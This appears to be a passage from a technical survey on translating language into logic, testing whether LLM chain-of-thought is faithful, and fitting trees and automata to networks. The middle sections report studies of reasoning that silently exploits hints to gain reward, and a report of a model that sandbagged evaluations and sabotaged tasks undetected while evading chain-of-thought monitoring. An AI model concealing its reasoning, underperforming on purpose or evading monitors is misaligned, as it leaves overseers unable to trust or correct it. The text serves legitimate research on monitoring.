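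A fixed vocabulary also makes the result easier to check, because a solver can compare two formulas directly if they use the same symbols. *Do LLMs Really Struggle at NL-FOL Translation?* (Brunello, Geatti and colleagues, 2025) gave models the symbols and their meanings along with each sentence. OpenAI's o3-mini produced a formula equivalent to the reference for 94% of 159 textbook exercises and 80% of 1,565 sentences from FOLIO, an expert-written dataset. The smaller GPT-4o-mini reached 84% and 73%. Later analyses found errors in FOLIO's reference formulas, so the models' true accuracy on it may be somewhat higher.

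### Constraining the output and returning errors

Instructions and examples in the prompt are often enough to get output in the right form. Grammar-constrained decoding is stricter. Before the model generates each token, a program determines the set A of tokens that could still lead to a valid formula. It sets the probability of all other tokens to zero and rescales the rest:

p′(token i) = p(token i) / Σⱼ∈A p(token j)

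After "Visitor(", for example, the program would allow a variable or a name but not "∧", the symbol for "and". This requires control over the sampling procedure. People have that control when they run a model themselves, and some providers offer it for certain output formats.

The guarantee holds only if the model finishes the formula before it reaches its length limit and the grammar covers everything the parser checks. *NL2LOGIC* (2026) tested an existing grammar-constrained method on sentences from FOLIO. That method produced valid formulas in 81% of cases with Gemma 2 27B but only 27% with the much smaller Llama 3.2 1B. Another method, which builds the formula's syntax tree piece by piece, reached 99% with both models.

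A solver, planner, compiler or interpreter then runs the output. If it reports an error, a script adds the error message to the prompt and asks the model for a corrected version. This repeats until the output passes or the model runs out of attempts. *PDDLCoder* (2026) distinguishes between syntax errors, descriptions for which no plan exists, and descriptions that lead to a plan for the wrong task, because each needs a different repair. A planner can't detect the last kind because it has only the formal description, not the original request.

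### A formula that parses but is wrong

Take the sentence "Every visitor without a badge is escorted". With ¬ for "not" and → for "if … then", a correct translation is

∀x ((Visitor(x) ∧ ¬HasBadge(x)) → Escorted(x))

A model might instead write

∀x (Visitor(x) ∧ ¬HasBadge(x) ∧ Escorted(x))

The second formula uses the same predicates and looks similar, but it means that everything in the world is a visitor, has no badge and is escorted. Some automatic checks catch the mistake and others don't:

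| Check | Correct formula | Wrong formula | Catches the mistake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it parse, with every variable bound by a quantifier? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Is it free of contradictions? | Yes | Yes | No |
| If Ann is a visitor without a badge, does it follow that she is escorted? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Is it compatible with the fact that Ben has a badge? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Does it follow that Carla, about whom nothing is known, is escorted? | No | Yes | Yes |
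| Is it equivalent to a correct reference formula? | Yes | No | Yes |

The wrong formula passes the most obvious test, the question about Ann, because it implies that everyone is escorted. Useful tests therefore include people the rule shouldn't apply to. In Ben's case, a solver can also report which statements contradict each other (here, the rule and the fact about Ben's badge), but not which of the two is wrong.

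The solver compares a formula with a reference by searching for a situation where one is true and the other is false. Here it could return a situation with a single visitor who has a badge and no escort. This test is decisive if the reference is correct, but someone who already has a correct formula has little need for the model's translation.

A missing condition can be harder to catch. If the model leaves out "visitor" and writes ∀x (¬HasBadge(x) → Escorted(x)), the formula passes every test in the table except the comparison with the reference. Exposing the mistake requires another test case, such as an employee with no badge and no escort.

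A language model may write rules with predicates it has invented. A rule about UnbadgedVisitor(x) reads well, but it never applies if the database only contains Visitor and HasBadge. Listing the permitted predicates in the grammar easily prevents this.

A mathematical statement can lose a condition in translation even when nothing appears to be missing. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) describes a statement that every nonempty set of square matrices closed under products and inverses contains the identity matrix. The Lean translation looks faithful, but Lean's mathematical library defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as zero. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore meets every condition but does not contain the identity. Three human reviewers gave this translation 10, 5 and 2 points out of 10.

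*Beyond Correctness* (2026) reports a cruder error, in which a Lean file compiled even though it defined "congruent number", a concept from number theory, as "True".

### Dependence on wording

Some mistakes come from ambiguity in the sentence rather than from the model. In *FOL-Proof*, Clark and Katz (2026) give the example "Every student read a book", which may or may not mean they all read the same book. They cite audits in which up to 48% of the sentences in a dataset had more than one legitimate reading. The word "a" can also be ambiguous between one thing and a whole kind. Brunello, Geatti and colleagues criticize the guidelines for a popular dataset for translating "A turtle has a shell and can swim" as a claim that at least one such turtle exists, although most people would take it as a statement about turtles in general.

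The visitor rule has a similar problem. "Visitors are escorted unless they have a badge" could be a paraphrase of the original sentence, but some readers would conclude that visitors with a badge are never escorted. One way to find such cases is to have the model translate several paraphrases and use a solver to check whether the formulas are equivalent. If they aren't, a person has to decide which reading was intended.

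### How often valid output has the right meaning

Two studies from 2026 report separate rates for valid form and correct meaning:

| Study and task | Model | Outputs | Valid form | Judged correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clark and Katz: long English sentences into first-order logic | Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Phi-3.5-mini combined | 3,000 | 57.1% | 23.1% |
| Zhang and colleagues: university mathematics into Lean | GPT-5.2, one attempt | 227 | 23.8% | 19.8% |
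| Same task | GPT-5.2 with compiler feedback and other tools | 227 | 87.2% | 57.7% |
| Same task | GPT-6 Astra, one attempt | 227 | 94.3% | 83.3% |
| Same task | Claude Opus 5.5, one attempt | 227 | 96.0% | 83.3% |

Clark and Katz used small models and deliberately difficult sentences, with 7 to 10 predicates each. Of the 1,712 formulas that parsed, 692 (40%) matched the reference. On three standard benchmarks with simpler sentences, 66% to 74% of the same models' translations were correct.

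Zhang and colleagues had no reference formulas, so they counted a translation as correct if it compiled and both GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave it at least 9 out of 10 points for faithfulness. In a random sample of 59 translations by another system, this test agreed with the majority of three human reviewers in 54 cases. The reviewers also examined all 67 translations by the GPT-5.2 agent that compiled but failed the test, and confirmed that 54 of them were wrong, so most of the gap between how many of the agent's translations compiled and how many passed reflects real errors.

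For the two newest models, the gap seems to come mostly from the judge's mistakes. GPT-5.2, the only judge of their translations, rejected 54 that compiled. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol reviewed these and classified only 4 as translation errors. This evidence is weaker than the human review, partly because Opus reviewed its own translations and partly because nobody reviewed the ones GPT-5.2 had accepted. The textbooks are also public, so both models may have seen the statements in training.

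A judge becomes less informative as the translations improve. Let e be the share of compiled translations that are wrong, m the share of wrong translations that the judge accepts, and f the share of correct ones that it rejects. Then

share of rejections that are real errors = e(1 − m) / [e(1 − m) + (1 − e)f]

If m and f are both 10% and 30% of the translations are wrong, 79% of the rejected translations really are wrong. If only 1% of the translations are wrong, the figure falls to 8%.

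Older models show much wider gaps between validity and correctness in other formal languages. *Planetarium* (2024) found that 94.4% of GPT-4o's PDDL descriptions were valid but only 24.8% were correct. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) tested translation into temporal logic, which expresses requirements about the order of events. Its own system, which combines a grammar with automatic repair, produced valid formulas 93.7% of the time but formulas with the right meaning only 27.8% of the time. With five examples in the prompt, 78.2% of GPT-4o's formulas were valid and 14.7% had the right meaning. Since GPT-4o is several generations old, these results are weak evidence about the size of the gap in current models.

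Returning error messages to a language model helps it write translations that compile more than it helps it write correct ones. When Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 access to the Lean compiler and no other tools, the number of translations that compiled rose from 54 to 203, and the number judged correct rose from 45 to 127. The feedback was clearly useful, but the number that compiled and were judged wrong also rose, from 9 to 76, so a user who checked only whether translations compiled would have accepted far more wrong ones.

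### Checking meaning without a reference

The most common way to check whether a translation keeps the original meaning is to ask another language model, but small models do this poorly. In Clark and Katz's experiment, Mistral-7B accepted 97.8% of the correct translations of long sentences but rejected only 4.8% of the wrong ones.

The paper's own method, FOL-Proof, uses a hand-built grammar of English to derive the possible readings of a sentence. A conventional program turns each reading into a formula, and the model's translation passes if a solver finds it equivalent to any of these formulas. The method rejects a translation only after comparing it with every reading it can handle, and gives no verdict if the search is incomplete. On the 3,000 translations of long sentences, its verdicts agreed with the reference in 99.7% of cases.

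The program would probably be less accurate on ordinary documents, because Clark and Katz adapted it to the conventions of each benchmark and it does not recognize synonyms in general. It also accepted a few readings that are grammatically possible but unnatural, such as "no A is P" for "some A is not P". When they used FOL-Proof to filter translations for a reasoning program and required every sentence in a problem to pass, all the reasoning program's answers were correct, but it could answer only 25.5% of the 20,058 questions in one benchmark.

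The method can also help to correct translations. Clark and Katz gave a model up to three attempts to repair each of 500 rejected translations. It repaired 4.8% without feedback, 22.8% with a short description of the error, and 62.6% when shown the formulas for the possible readings. In that last case the model could copy a formula, so the 62.6% is little evidence of its ability to find its own mistakes.

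### Symbols for a separate program

A model can also turn an image or a text into symbols only, and leave an ordinary program to compute the answer from them. Stein, Velingker and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models*. They used foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data that can handle many tasks without further training.

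One example comes from CLEVR, a dataset of questions about pictures of simple objects. The system had to name the material of a green cylinder that is the same size as a yellow metal cube. It answered "rubber", but the correct answer is metal. The symbols that the program received show that the error came from Google's Gemini, which had identified the cylinder as rubber. The program correctly passed this on. If Gemini had answered the question directly, it would have been hard to tell whether it had misjudged the material, picked the wrong object or made a mistake in its reasoning. However, the symbols don't show what in the image led Gemini to "rubber", because that step took place inside the network.

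A correct final answer does not prove that the symbols are correct. Stein and colleagues compared the foundation models with Scallop, a system that trains a small network together with the program and checks only the final answer. On a task about family relationships, Scallop's network once produced the false fact that Benjamin was Timothy's son, and the program derived the correct answer from it. Among the questions that Scallop got right and the system with Gemini got wrong, Scallop had the correct symbols in none of the family cases and 14% of the CLEVR cases. People who want to use the symbols, and not only the answer, therefore need to check them separately.

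In these experiments, people wrote the programs in advance. Models can write them too, but Stein and colleagues give an example of ChatGPT writing incorrect code for a CLEVR question.

*Large Language Models are Interpretable Learners* (Wang, Si and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to help build a decision tree from labelled examples. At each node, the model writes a plain-English rule for telling the examples apart. The procedure then splits the examples according to the model's predictions and expands the branch with the most errors. One task was to identify creatures from a video game newer than most models' training data, so the rules had to come from the examples.

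The branches of such a tree are symbolic, but the tests at its nodes are English instructions that a language model has to interpret. The result of a test for a "long tail", for example, depends on how that model interprets "long". The same tree may therefore classify a creature differently when another model or a person applies it.

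## Whether a model's text describes the model

A language model asked for its loan-approval rule may write a formula that parses, contains no contradiction and reads like a bank's policy, but it may not follow that formula when deciding on loans. Anyone who treats the formula as a description of the model assumes that the model's statements about itself match its behaviour, or even the computation behind it.

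A model's text can fail to describe the model in three ways. It can give reasons that did not produce the answer, omit knowledge stored in the model, or make different claims when a question is reworded.

### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

Many language models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Reasoning models are language models that have learned to write long chains of thought. A chain of thought is faithful if it matches the process that led to the answer. This is causal faithfulness applied to the model's own account of that process.

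Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that a model's chain of thought can omit a decisive influence on its answer. They added cues to their prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) reports that accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a set of tasks, and that the chains of thought gave a misleading impression of how the models reached their answers.

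In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, using a method that *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes and reuses. The model answers a multiple-choice question, then gets the same question with a hint pointing to a particular answer. If it switches to that answer, the hint presumably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the chain of thought mentions it. Claude's chain of thought mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%. When further training made models exploit hints more often to earn rewards, their chains of thought mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

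Young ran the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models. Each model answered 498 questions from two standard benchmarks, once without a hint and once with each of six hints pointing to a wrong answer. One hint moved the wrong answer to the top of the list, and it rarely worked. The five written hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases.

Young used two methods to decide whether a chain of thought acknowledged the hint. In the first, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. In the second, any typical phrase, such as "the professor believes", counted as an acknowledgement, and a panel of three models judged only the chains of thought without one.

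| Hint | Cases | Acknowledged, according to Claude | Acknowledged, according to phrases and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question contain an answer key | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
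| Someone obtained the answer key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| All five | 10,276 | 69.7% | 82.6% |

The two methods' results differ most for the professor's opinion. Nearly all the texts seem to mention it, but Claude judged that only about half rely on it. A reader therefore needs to know whether an acknowledgement rate counts mentions or admitted reliance.

The models also differed widely. With Claude as the judge, ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash acknowledged 39.7% of the hints that changed its answer, while DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale acknowledged 89.9%. Model size explained almost none of the variation. DeepSeek-R1 reached 74.8%, nearly twice the figure from Chen and colleagues, but Young's hints were more explicit, the judge used a broader criterion, and the model may have changed between the studies. Chen and colleagues found that unfaithful chains of thought tended to be longer,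 while Young found no consistent relationship between length and faithfulness.

People who see only the final answer learn much less. A keyword search found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young suggests that the models suppress acknowledgement of the hint, but the prompt only asked them to select an answer, so a short reply would leave out the hint anyway.

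### What an unmentioned hint proves

A model may change its answer by chance rather than because of a hint, in which case its reasoning is not unfaithful for leaving the hint out. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet twice on 198 questions without any hint. The model got 52 questions wrong the first time and 16 of those (31%) right the second time. If the second run had included a hint with the correct answer, some of these switches would have looked like unfaithful reasoning. This problem is less likely in Young's design, because the hints pointed to wrong answers and the sampling temperature was 0.

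Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that a chain of thought can be incomplete without being unfaithful. A transformer computes many things in parallel, so any step-by-step account in English has to leave something out. They repeated the hint test with three small models, and it classified at least 80% of the chains of thought as unfaithful. They then replaced these chains with three dots to see whether the answer changed, which would mean the text had mattered. With the professor hint, the answer changed in about 20% to 40% of cases for Llama 3.2 3B, but generally in less than 20% for the other two models.

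They also drew 128 samples per question and calculated the probability that at least one of k chains of thought mentions the hint. If n samples switched to the hinted answer and c of them mention the hint, this is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples from n. With the professor hint, Google's Gemma 3 4B reached almost 0.9 for k = 16, and the two Llama models stayed below 0.5. With hints in the form of metadata or black squares next to the answer, more samples made little difference. Zaman and Srivastava take the increase for the professor hint as a sign of incompleteness. This is weak evidence, however, because the probability rises quickly even if mentions are rare. If each sample mentioned the hint with a probability of only 13%, 16 independent samples would contain at least one mention 89% of the time. The other chains of thought would still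 omit it.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes two paths by which a prompt could affect a model's answer, either through the chain of thought or directly. Zaman and Srivastava separated the two and found that part of the influence of a hint in the prompt can pass through a chain of thought that doesn't mention it, so text that omits the hint can still help to produce the answer.

This defence helps only a little when the goal is to extract a rule. If the professor's opinion changes the answer, a rule that leaves out that opinion will make wrong predictions, whether the account it was drawn from was unfaithful or just incomplete.

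The hint test also can't show that a model settled on its answer before writing the reasoning. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) points out that the test shows only that the answer changed and the text didn't say why. Evidence about the order has to come from inside the model. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* describes a model that was given a trigonometry problem and a hint that the answer is 4. An analysis of the model's internals indicated that it had worked backwards from the hint and chosen the intermediate value 0.8 because it leads to 4, although the text looked like an ordinary calculation.

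### Two accounts of 36 + 59

The clearest comparison between a model's account and its computation uses a simple sum. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku to answer 36 + 59 in one word. It correctly answered 95. When they asked how it got that answer, it described the method taught in school, which is to add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, and add the tens.

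The researchers also traced which internal features contributed to the answer and found two parallel paths. One path combines approximate values, a number near 36 and a number near 60, to get a sum near 92. The other uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, and looks up that their sum ends in 5. Together, "near 92" and "ends in 5" give 95. The same features appeared when they analysed the sum within the longer conversation that contained the explanation. They found no step in which the model carries a 1.

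An intervention supports this account of the last digit. The feature for adding 6 and 9 is also active in other contexts, including a journal citation where the model has to predict the year 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998, as expected from 9 + 9 = 18.

Lindsey and colleagues say that their tracing method gives them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that even the successful cases capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The method may therefore have missed something that resembles carrying, but none of the evidence favours the model's account. There is also a plausible reason for the mismatch. The model learned to explain addition from explanations in its training text, but it learned to add by having its weights adjusted until the sums came out right, so its explanation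 need not match how it adds.

The explanation correctly describes how to add 36 and 59. It would make a good symbolic rule for addition and would predict the model's answer, but it does not describe the model's internal computation.

### Knowledge that the answers don't reveal

A model may also hold information that its answers don't contain. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, call this hidden knowledge and give a way to measure it. They start from a question and a list of possible answers, some correct and some not. A scoring method gives each answer a number, and the model's knowledge according to that method is

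K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer)

They compared three methods that use only the model's outputs with one that uses its activations. Two of the output-based methods use the probability that the model generates the answer, one of them corrected for the answer's length. The third shows the model the answer and uses the probability that it responds "True". The internal method is a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's activations for a question and an answer. They trained it on labelled answers to other questions to tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

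One of the questions was which company makes the Volvo B58. This is a bus from Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine called B58. Gemma 2 9B gave the following scores:

| Answer | Correct? | Probability of generating it | Probability of "True" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
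| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs in the right order | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

Gekhman and colleagues repeated this for about 1,700 questions and three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, sampling 1,000 answers per question. They added the correct answer to the samples if the model had not produced it. On average, K was 40% higher with the probe than with the best output-based method. The difference was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama 3 8B. In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above all the incorrect ones even though the model never produced it in 1,000 samples.

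So a fact missing from a knowledge base such as GPTKB may still be present in the model in some form, and asking the same question again may never bring it out. How much "present" means is debatable, though. The probe gave the right answer, Volvo Buses, a score of only 0.465, so a threshold of 0.5 would have marked it incorrect along with the wrong answers. Unlike the output-based methods, the probe was also trained. The definition of hidden knowledge requires the probe to beat every possible output-based method, but the study tested only three, so a better question might close some of the gap.

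One such improvement is to ask the model whether a given answer is true, which worked better than using the probability of generating that answer for every model and every type of question. For Llama, this accounts for much of the smaller gap. So someone with a list of candidate answers can learn more by having the model check them than by asking an open question.

### Statements that depend on the question

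The Volvo example also shows that the extracted fact depends on the question. An open question would usually yield the triple (Volvo B58, manufacturer, BMW). If asked to confirm the answers one at a time, the model would probably accept BMW, BMW Group, Volvo and Volvo Buses, since "True" has a probability above 0.9 for all four. The first two contradict the last two, so none of the triples should be called the model's view of who makes the bus. Reversing a question can have a similar effect, as with the marriages for which GPT-4.1 could usually name only one partner's spouse.

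The wording also affects statements about the model's own reasoning. Anthropic reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged hints from an expert in 60% of cases, but never hints in the form of code for a grading program. METR later found that the results were sensitive to how such hints were presented. The difference between 60% and 0% may therefore be due as much to the format of the hints as to their content.

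### Reasoning that a task requires

Chains of thought can still be useful evidence. METR argues that they are more like a scratchpad than a narrative about the model's reasoning. A model doesn't need to write about a hint it can use immediately, but if it has to work something out in several steps, those steps are likely to appear in the text.

To test this, METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3 235B mathematical problems that the models had failed to solve in ten attempts, along with clues to the answers. Some clues stated the answer outright, while others required work, such as counting the characters in a string and adding 4,002. The answers were whole numbers rather than options A to D, so the models were unlikely to guess them.

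METR examined 21,272 runs with clues that the models couldn't use without written reasoning. In only three is it plausible that the model neither mentioned the clue nor showed the steps it took to decipher it. However, the models did not reliably admit to using the clue, which is a stricter standard of faithfulness. For example, a chain of thought might correctly carry out the calculation in the clue but claim that the idea of multiplying 8 by 2 came from a dream.

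METR also had OpenAI's o3 read the chains of thought, without showing it the clues, and decide whether the model had used one. It recognized 99.3% of the runs with a clue and 96.2% of those without. These figures may be too high, because the runs without clues involved easier problems and METR had used unusual prompts to make the models rely on the clues.

The result does not extend to influences that need no written steps. METR gives the example of a model that considers a protected characteristic when reviewing a job application. Many of the rules auditors want to extract, such as a rule that links gender to loan decisions, describe such influences.

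Newer models may also reveal less. OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra (September 3, 2026) reports that the model is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that misbehaviour is harder to detect from its chain of thought. A chain of thought can be useful for monitoring without being faithful in every detail. Astra can better control what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI's testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and sometimes carry out sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI found no evidence of hidden messages in innocuous text.

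OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring, but the decrease in monitorability doesn't seem to be limited to those tests. *Astra is hard to monitor*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, quotes the model's system card as reporting decreases on the company's standard evaluations and giving results both with and without pressure to evade monitoring. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the card as calling the decrease "substantial" and finding it for most output lengths. METR's 2025 results therefore can't be assumed to apply to current models.

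### Checks that need only text

Someone who can only exchange text with a model can still test its descriptions of itself. Suppose the model outputs this rule: approve a loan if the applicant earns at least $40,000 a year and has missed no payment in the past two years.

The simplest check is to ask the model for its rule several times, wording the question differently and starting a new conversation each time. Some of the questions can ask when the model refuses a loan instead of when it approves one. A solver can then check whether the answers are equivalent, as it can with paraphrases of a sentence. If they are not, there is no single stated rule to test. Equivalent answers show that the statement is stable, but it may still be wrong, because a model can repeat a textbook explanation in any wording.

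When a model writes out its steps, a reader can follow them literally and see whether they lead to the model's answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* mentions cases in which a step contained an error that the model later corrected without saying so. Following the written steps would have led to a different answer, so they can't be the whole computation. When a model writes a program and an interpreter runs it, the program does produce the answer, but we still don't know why the model wrote that program.

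Counterfactual inputs, which differ from an original input in one respect, test a model's stated reasons. If the model refuses an application and gives a missed payment as the reason, a tester can remove the missed payment and resubmit the application. A second refusal means that the missed payment was not the only reason. Low income may have been enough by itself, so conditions are worth changing together as well as separately.

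The same method can expose reasons that are missing from the model's explanation. Suppose an auditor submits 500 pairs of applications, each pair identical except that one has a man's first name and the other a woman's, and the model approves only one application in 40 of the pairs. If it approves the man in 20 of those pairs and the woman in the other 20, random variation is enough to explain the differences. If the split is 35 to 5, the name almost certainly matters, and the stated rule is incomplete. Someone who counted only the differing decisions could mistake chance for bias, just as chance can look like the effect of a hint.

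Repeated runs also help in judging how far to trust a model's stated reasons. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found that answers with less faithful reasoning tended to be more uncertain. If the decision on an application changes from run to run, the reasons given for it deserve less trust, but a stable decision doesn't guarantee that the reasons are faithful.

The last check measures the stated rule's fidelity by comparing the rule with the model's later decisions. The model should make these decisions in new conversations, because if the rule is still in its context, it may follow the rule for that reason alone. The test cases should include applicants just above and just below $40,000 and others with a single old missed payment, since a wrong rule can match the model's decisions on all the easy cases.

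Claude's account of carrying the 1 could pass all of these checks. It is easy to rephrase, its steps lead to 95, and it correctly predicts what happens when 36 becomes 37. Text can thus be enough to refute a self-description, but not to confirm how the model computes its answers. If the loan rule fails, one can still fit a new rule to the recorded decisions without relying on the model's explanation.

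## Fitting trees and automata to a network's answers

Fitting a surrogate to recorded decisions also works for networks that produce no text, such as a classifier of medical records. The task is easier than ordinary machine learning in that labeled data never run out, since the network can label any input, including inputs nobody has collected.

### From a full table to a sample

Eight queries, one for each possible input, show that the three-input unit outputs 1 when at least two of a, b and c are 1, and 0 otherwise. A decision tree with six leaves reproduces the full table:

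| Path through the tree | Answer |
|---|---|
| a = 0, b = 0 | 0 |
| a = 0, b = 1, c = 0 | 0 |
| a = 0, b = 1, c = 1 | 1 |
| a = 1, b = 0, c = 0 | 0 |
| a = 1, b = 0, c = 1 | 1 |
| a = 1, b = 1 | 1 |

The M-of-N rule "at least 2 of a, b and c" expresses the same thing in one line, and someone who can see the weights can derive it without querying the network.

Each additional binary input doubles the size of a complete table of the network's answers. Filling the table for 20 inputs takes 1,048,576 queries, which is feasible for a small network on one's own computer but expensive when using a service that charges per request. With 40 inputs it takes about a trillion queries, so in practice people have to sample the possible inputs.

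A small random sample can be enough to test a finished surrogate, regardless of how many possible inputs there are. If the surrogate disagrees with the network on a share ε of inputs, the probability of finding no disagreement in n random test inputs is (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 5%, this probability falls below 5% after 59 inputs, and for ε = 0.1% after about 3,000.

Fidelity also depends heavily on the distribution of the test inputs. Suppose a network with 20 inputs applies the at-least-two rule to a, b and c, but gives the opposite answer whenever the other 17 inputs are all 1. If all inputs are equally likely, the simple rule is wrong in only one of 131,072 cases, so its fidelity is above 99.99%, and a test with 3,000 inputs will miss the exception about 98% of the time. But if the 17 inputs record whether 17 sensors are working, they will usually all be 1 in practice, so the simple rule will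 usually be wrong and its fidelity will be close to zero.

*Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) cites a result by Vidal and Schiffer that any random forest can be turned into a single decision tree that gives the same answer on every input. The conversion requires the forest's structure, not just its answers. Even checking whether a given tree matches a forest is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case.

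### How TREPAN grows a tree

The classic algorithm for fitting a tree to a network's answers is TREPAN, which Craven and Shavlik published in 1996 in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*. It works as follows:

1. The network labels all the training examples, and its answers replace the true labels.
2. TREPAN picks the leaf whose expansion could improve fidelity the most. It estimates this as the share of inputs that reach the leaf, multiplied by the share of those on which the tree and the network disagree. A leaf with 10% of the inputs and 40% disagreement (0.04) therefore comes before one with 40% of the inputs and 5% disagreement (0.02).
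3. If too few examples reach that leaf, TREPAN generates more and has the network label them. Craven and Shavlik required at least 1,000 examples for every split.
4. It looks for the single condition that best separates the network's answers, then tries to improve it by building an M-of-N test. For example, it may extend "2 of a, b" to "2 of a, b, c" or "3 of a, b, c".
5. A branch stops growing when almost all its inputs get the same answer. In the experiments, this meant being 95% confident that at least 95% of them do. The whole tree stops at a size limit, which Craven and Shavlik set at 15 internal nodes (the nodes that contain tests).

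The third step gives TREPAN its main advantage over training a tree on the original data. One of the datasets contained 303 heart patients. After four even splits, about 19 would remain in each branch, too few to choose a good test. TREPAN would add more than 980 artificial patients who meet the conditions along that branch.

Those patients may be unrealistic, because TREPAN draws each variable separately from its distribution in the training data. It can combine an age and a blood pressure that never occur together, and the tree may then use some of its 15 nodes to imitate the network's answers about such patients. Bastani and colleagues reduce this problem by fitting several overlapping clusters to the training data and drawing new inputs from those, which preserves some of the relationships between variables.

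Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on small networks with at most 40 hidden units. They compared its trees with those of C4.5, a standard algorithm that learns from the original data:

| Task | Network accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN fidelity | Internal nodes, TREPAN / C4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 81.8% | 71.0% | 94.1% | 11.8 / 17.5 |
| Promoters (DNA) | 90.6% | 87.6% | 84.4% | 85.7% | 9.2 / 11.2 |
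| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 91.4% | 90.3% | 92.4% | 10.0 / 155.0 |
| Votes in Congress | 92.2% | 90.8% | 89.2% | 95.9% | 11.2 / 20.1 |

TREPAN's trees were more accurate than C4.5's on all four tasks, although the difference for promoters was not statistically significant. TREPAN's trees are more complex than their node counts suggest, because one M-of-N test can list several conditions. On the heart disease task, TREPAN's trees averaged 20.8 conditions and C4.5's averaged 17.5.

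High fidelity does not guarantee such a gain in accuracy. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) studied surrogates for networks that predict numbers. Some matched their network closely but missed what made it better than simpler models, and in several cases they were less accurate than a linear model trained directly on the data.

### Learning an automaton by asking questions

A tree takes a fixed list of inputs, but many networks read sequences of any length. The natural surrogate for these networks is a deterministic finite automaton, which reads a string one letter at a time, updates its state after each letter, and accepts the string if the final state is an accepting state.

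Angluin's L* algorithm (1987) learns such an automaton through two kinds of query. A membership query checks whether the network accepts a particular string. An equivalence query checks whether a proposed automaton agrees with the network on every string and, if not, returns a counterexample, a string on which they differ.

Suppose a network accepts strings of 0s and 1s unless they contain two 1s in a row. L* first tries the empty string, "0" and "1", and the network accepts all three. The simplest automaton that fits has one state and accepts everything. An equivalence query returns the counterexample "11". L* now adds a column to its table that records what happens when another 1 follows:

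| String so far | Accepted? | Accepted with another 1? | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | Yes | Yes | A |
| 0 | Yes | Yes | A |
| 1 | Yes | No | B |
| 10 | Yes | Yes | A |
| 11 | No | No | C |
| 110 | No | No | C |
| 111 | No | No | C |

Strings with identical rows belong to the same state. State A means that the last letter was not a 1, B means that it was, and C means that two 1s have already occurred in a row. The table also shows the automaton's transitions. For example, a 0 leads from B back to A because "10" has the same row as the empty string. L* needed 11 different membership queries and two equivalence queries, the second of which found no counterexample.

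For an automaton with n states, k letters and e columns, the table has at most n(1 + k)e entries. With ten states, three letters and ten columns, the limit is 400 entries. If the letters are instead the 50,000 tokens of a language model's vocabulary, the limit is about five million.

One can answer a membership query simply by running the network, but equivalence queries are hard because nobody can try every string. *Inference of Deterministic Finite Automata via Q-Learning* (2025) notes that answers to equivalence queries are often only statistical, and that high accuracy may require extensive testing.

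### Automata from recurrent networks

*Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) presents a better way to answer equivalence queries, but it requires looking inside the network. A recurrent network carries a vector of activations, its hidden state, from one letter to the next. The method divides the space of these vectors into regions and treats each region as one state of a second, cruder automaton, which it compares with the one from L*.

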